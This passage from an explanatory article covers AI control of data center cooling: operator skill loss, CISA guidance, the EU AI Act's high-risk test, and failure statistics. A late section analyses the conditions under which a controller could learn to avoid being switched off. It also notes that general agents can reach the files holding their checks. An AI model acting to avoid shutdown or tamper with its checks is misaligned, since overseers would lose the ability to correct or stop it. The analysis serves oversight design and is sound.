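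### Keeping operators ready

The design also relies on people to take over when the software can't handle a situation. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may misread its output, miss a danger because the AI missed it, or lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agencies advise caution with AI that acts directly on equipment, because a problem can grow before the operators know about it.

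The recommendation system kept Google's operators in practice because they entered the settings themselves. Under direct control, they practice only during failovers, overrides and drills. If a plant fails over once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will see a failover about once in five years. A more reliable controller may therefore leave operators less prepared, and the situations in which they have to take over will be more unusual.

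The BCOOLER trials avoided part of this problem by accident, because alternating with the rules every day exercised the fallback for three months. A permanent installation could get much of the same benefit by running under the rules for one day a month. If the controller saves 30%, this would reduce the average saving to about 29%. Google hasn't said whether it runs such days. They would test the rules and the switch, but operators would still need separate practice at running the plant by hand, which is what the workers at Aurora got wrong.

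### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

CISA and its partners wrote their guidance for owners of critical infrastructure, and following it is voluntary. Google's 2018 design, published seven years earlier, matches some of the recommendations and departs from others:

| Recommendation | Google's 2018 design |
|---|---|
| Be able to return to conventional automation or manual control | Rules on site, and human override at any time |
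| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | Failover when the controller violates a safety constraint |
| Limit active control by AI without a person in the loop | Operators supervise but don't approve each setting |
| Send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access into it | The cloud sends settings into the site every five minutes |
| Check the AI against other sensors | Not described |
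| Keep staff able to run the equipment without AI | Not described |

The advice about network access concerns attackers more than faulty predictions. Someone who took over the cloud software could send harmful settings to every connected plant. The checks at the data center would limit the damage, because a local limit on a pump's speed applies whether a bad command comes from an intruder or a poorly trained network. An attacker could still choose the worst settings within those limits.

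The EU AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the European Commission would apply this category, and a cooling optimizer would probably fall outside it.

First, a provider of data center or cloud services can qualify only if an EU country has designated it as a critical entity under a separate directive. Second, the system must directly protect people or property from physical harm. The Commission counts an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center but excludes systems that only optimize efficiency or cost. It would also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so a plant's rule-based controller would count in the optimizer's favor.

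It is still arguable whether a cooling controller should be excluded. The Commission excludes software that analyzes traffic flow, partly because it doesn't directly trigger changes, but includes AI that adjusts traffic lights. A cooling controller does trigger changes, and bad ones could overheat expensive equipment. However, its purpose is to save energy, and the Commission's test depends on purpose. A company that used a learned model to monitor a dangerous plant and decide when to shut it down would have a much weaker case for exclusion.

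The Commission also writes that human involvement doesn't change whether a system's purpose falls within a listed category, although it can help show that the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. So Google's move from recommendations to direct control, which removed a person from every decision, would not by itself make the system high-risk.

The European Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties for this category apply from December 2, 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Systems already in service by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterward.

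### Two readings of the record

The cooling deployments can be read as evidence that a bounded optimizer can safely control real machinery. Google used one in several data centers, BCOOLER ran two plants on alternate days, and Zhan and colleagues' controller ran in a commercial data center for more than 2,000 hours. None of these teams reports a serious cooling failure caused by its controller.

The published trials cover too few hours to show much about rare failures. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, and each hour carries the same small risk, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n per hour, at 95% confidence. BCOOLER had roughly 1,000 hours of data at each of two sites. Even if no serious failure occurred in those 2,000 hours, the trials couldn't rule out one every 670 hours, or about every four weeks. Showing that serious failures happen less than once in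 ten years per plant would take about 30 plant-years without one. Google may well have that much experience, but it hasn't published the figures.

On a narrower reading, the record covers only systems that could not represent their overseers or act on them. Luo and colleagues describe a "facility configuration", a file in which engineers defined every sensor BCOOLER could read, every setting it could change, its objective and its limits. Trane's staff controlled the switch that gave BCOOLER control, and that switch was not among the twelve settings it could change.

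To learn to avoid being switched off, a controller would need readings that help predict it, settings that affect it and a reward that falls when it happens. BCOOLER met these conditions only to a small degree. It predicted whether the water would break a limit, and a large enough violation removed it from control of the plant. But it stayed within the limits because the software discarded settings predicted to break them. Losing control could affect its reward only through the extra energy used in the next 15 minutes, and none of its readings or settings related to an operator's decision to turn it off by hand.

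The design supports only limited conclusions about other systems. The off switch worked at a plant where the controller had no way to oppose it, so the record can't show how well a switch would work against one that could. Good behavior under tight limits also doesn't show that an optimizer shares its engineers' aims.

General-purpose AI agents, which can write code and operate computers, meet few of the conditions that made the cooling controllers workable. Nobody can list all their possible actions and give each a safe range. Their tasks may last for hours, often no instrument can measure their success, and there may be no older system to take over halfway through. Some can read about the checks on them or reach the files where those checks are stored. CISA and its partners advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.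 Engineers could still apply one rule from the Trane sites to such agents. After anyone turned BCOOLER off, only a person at Trane could turn it back on.
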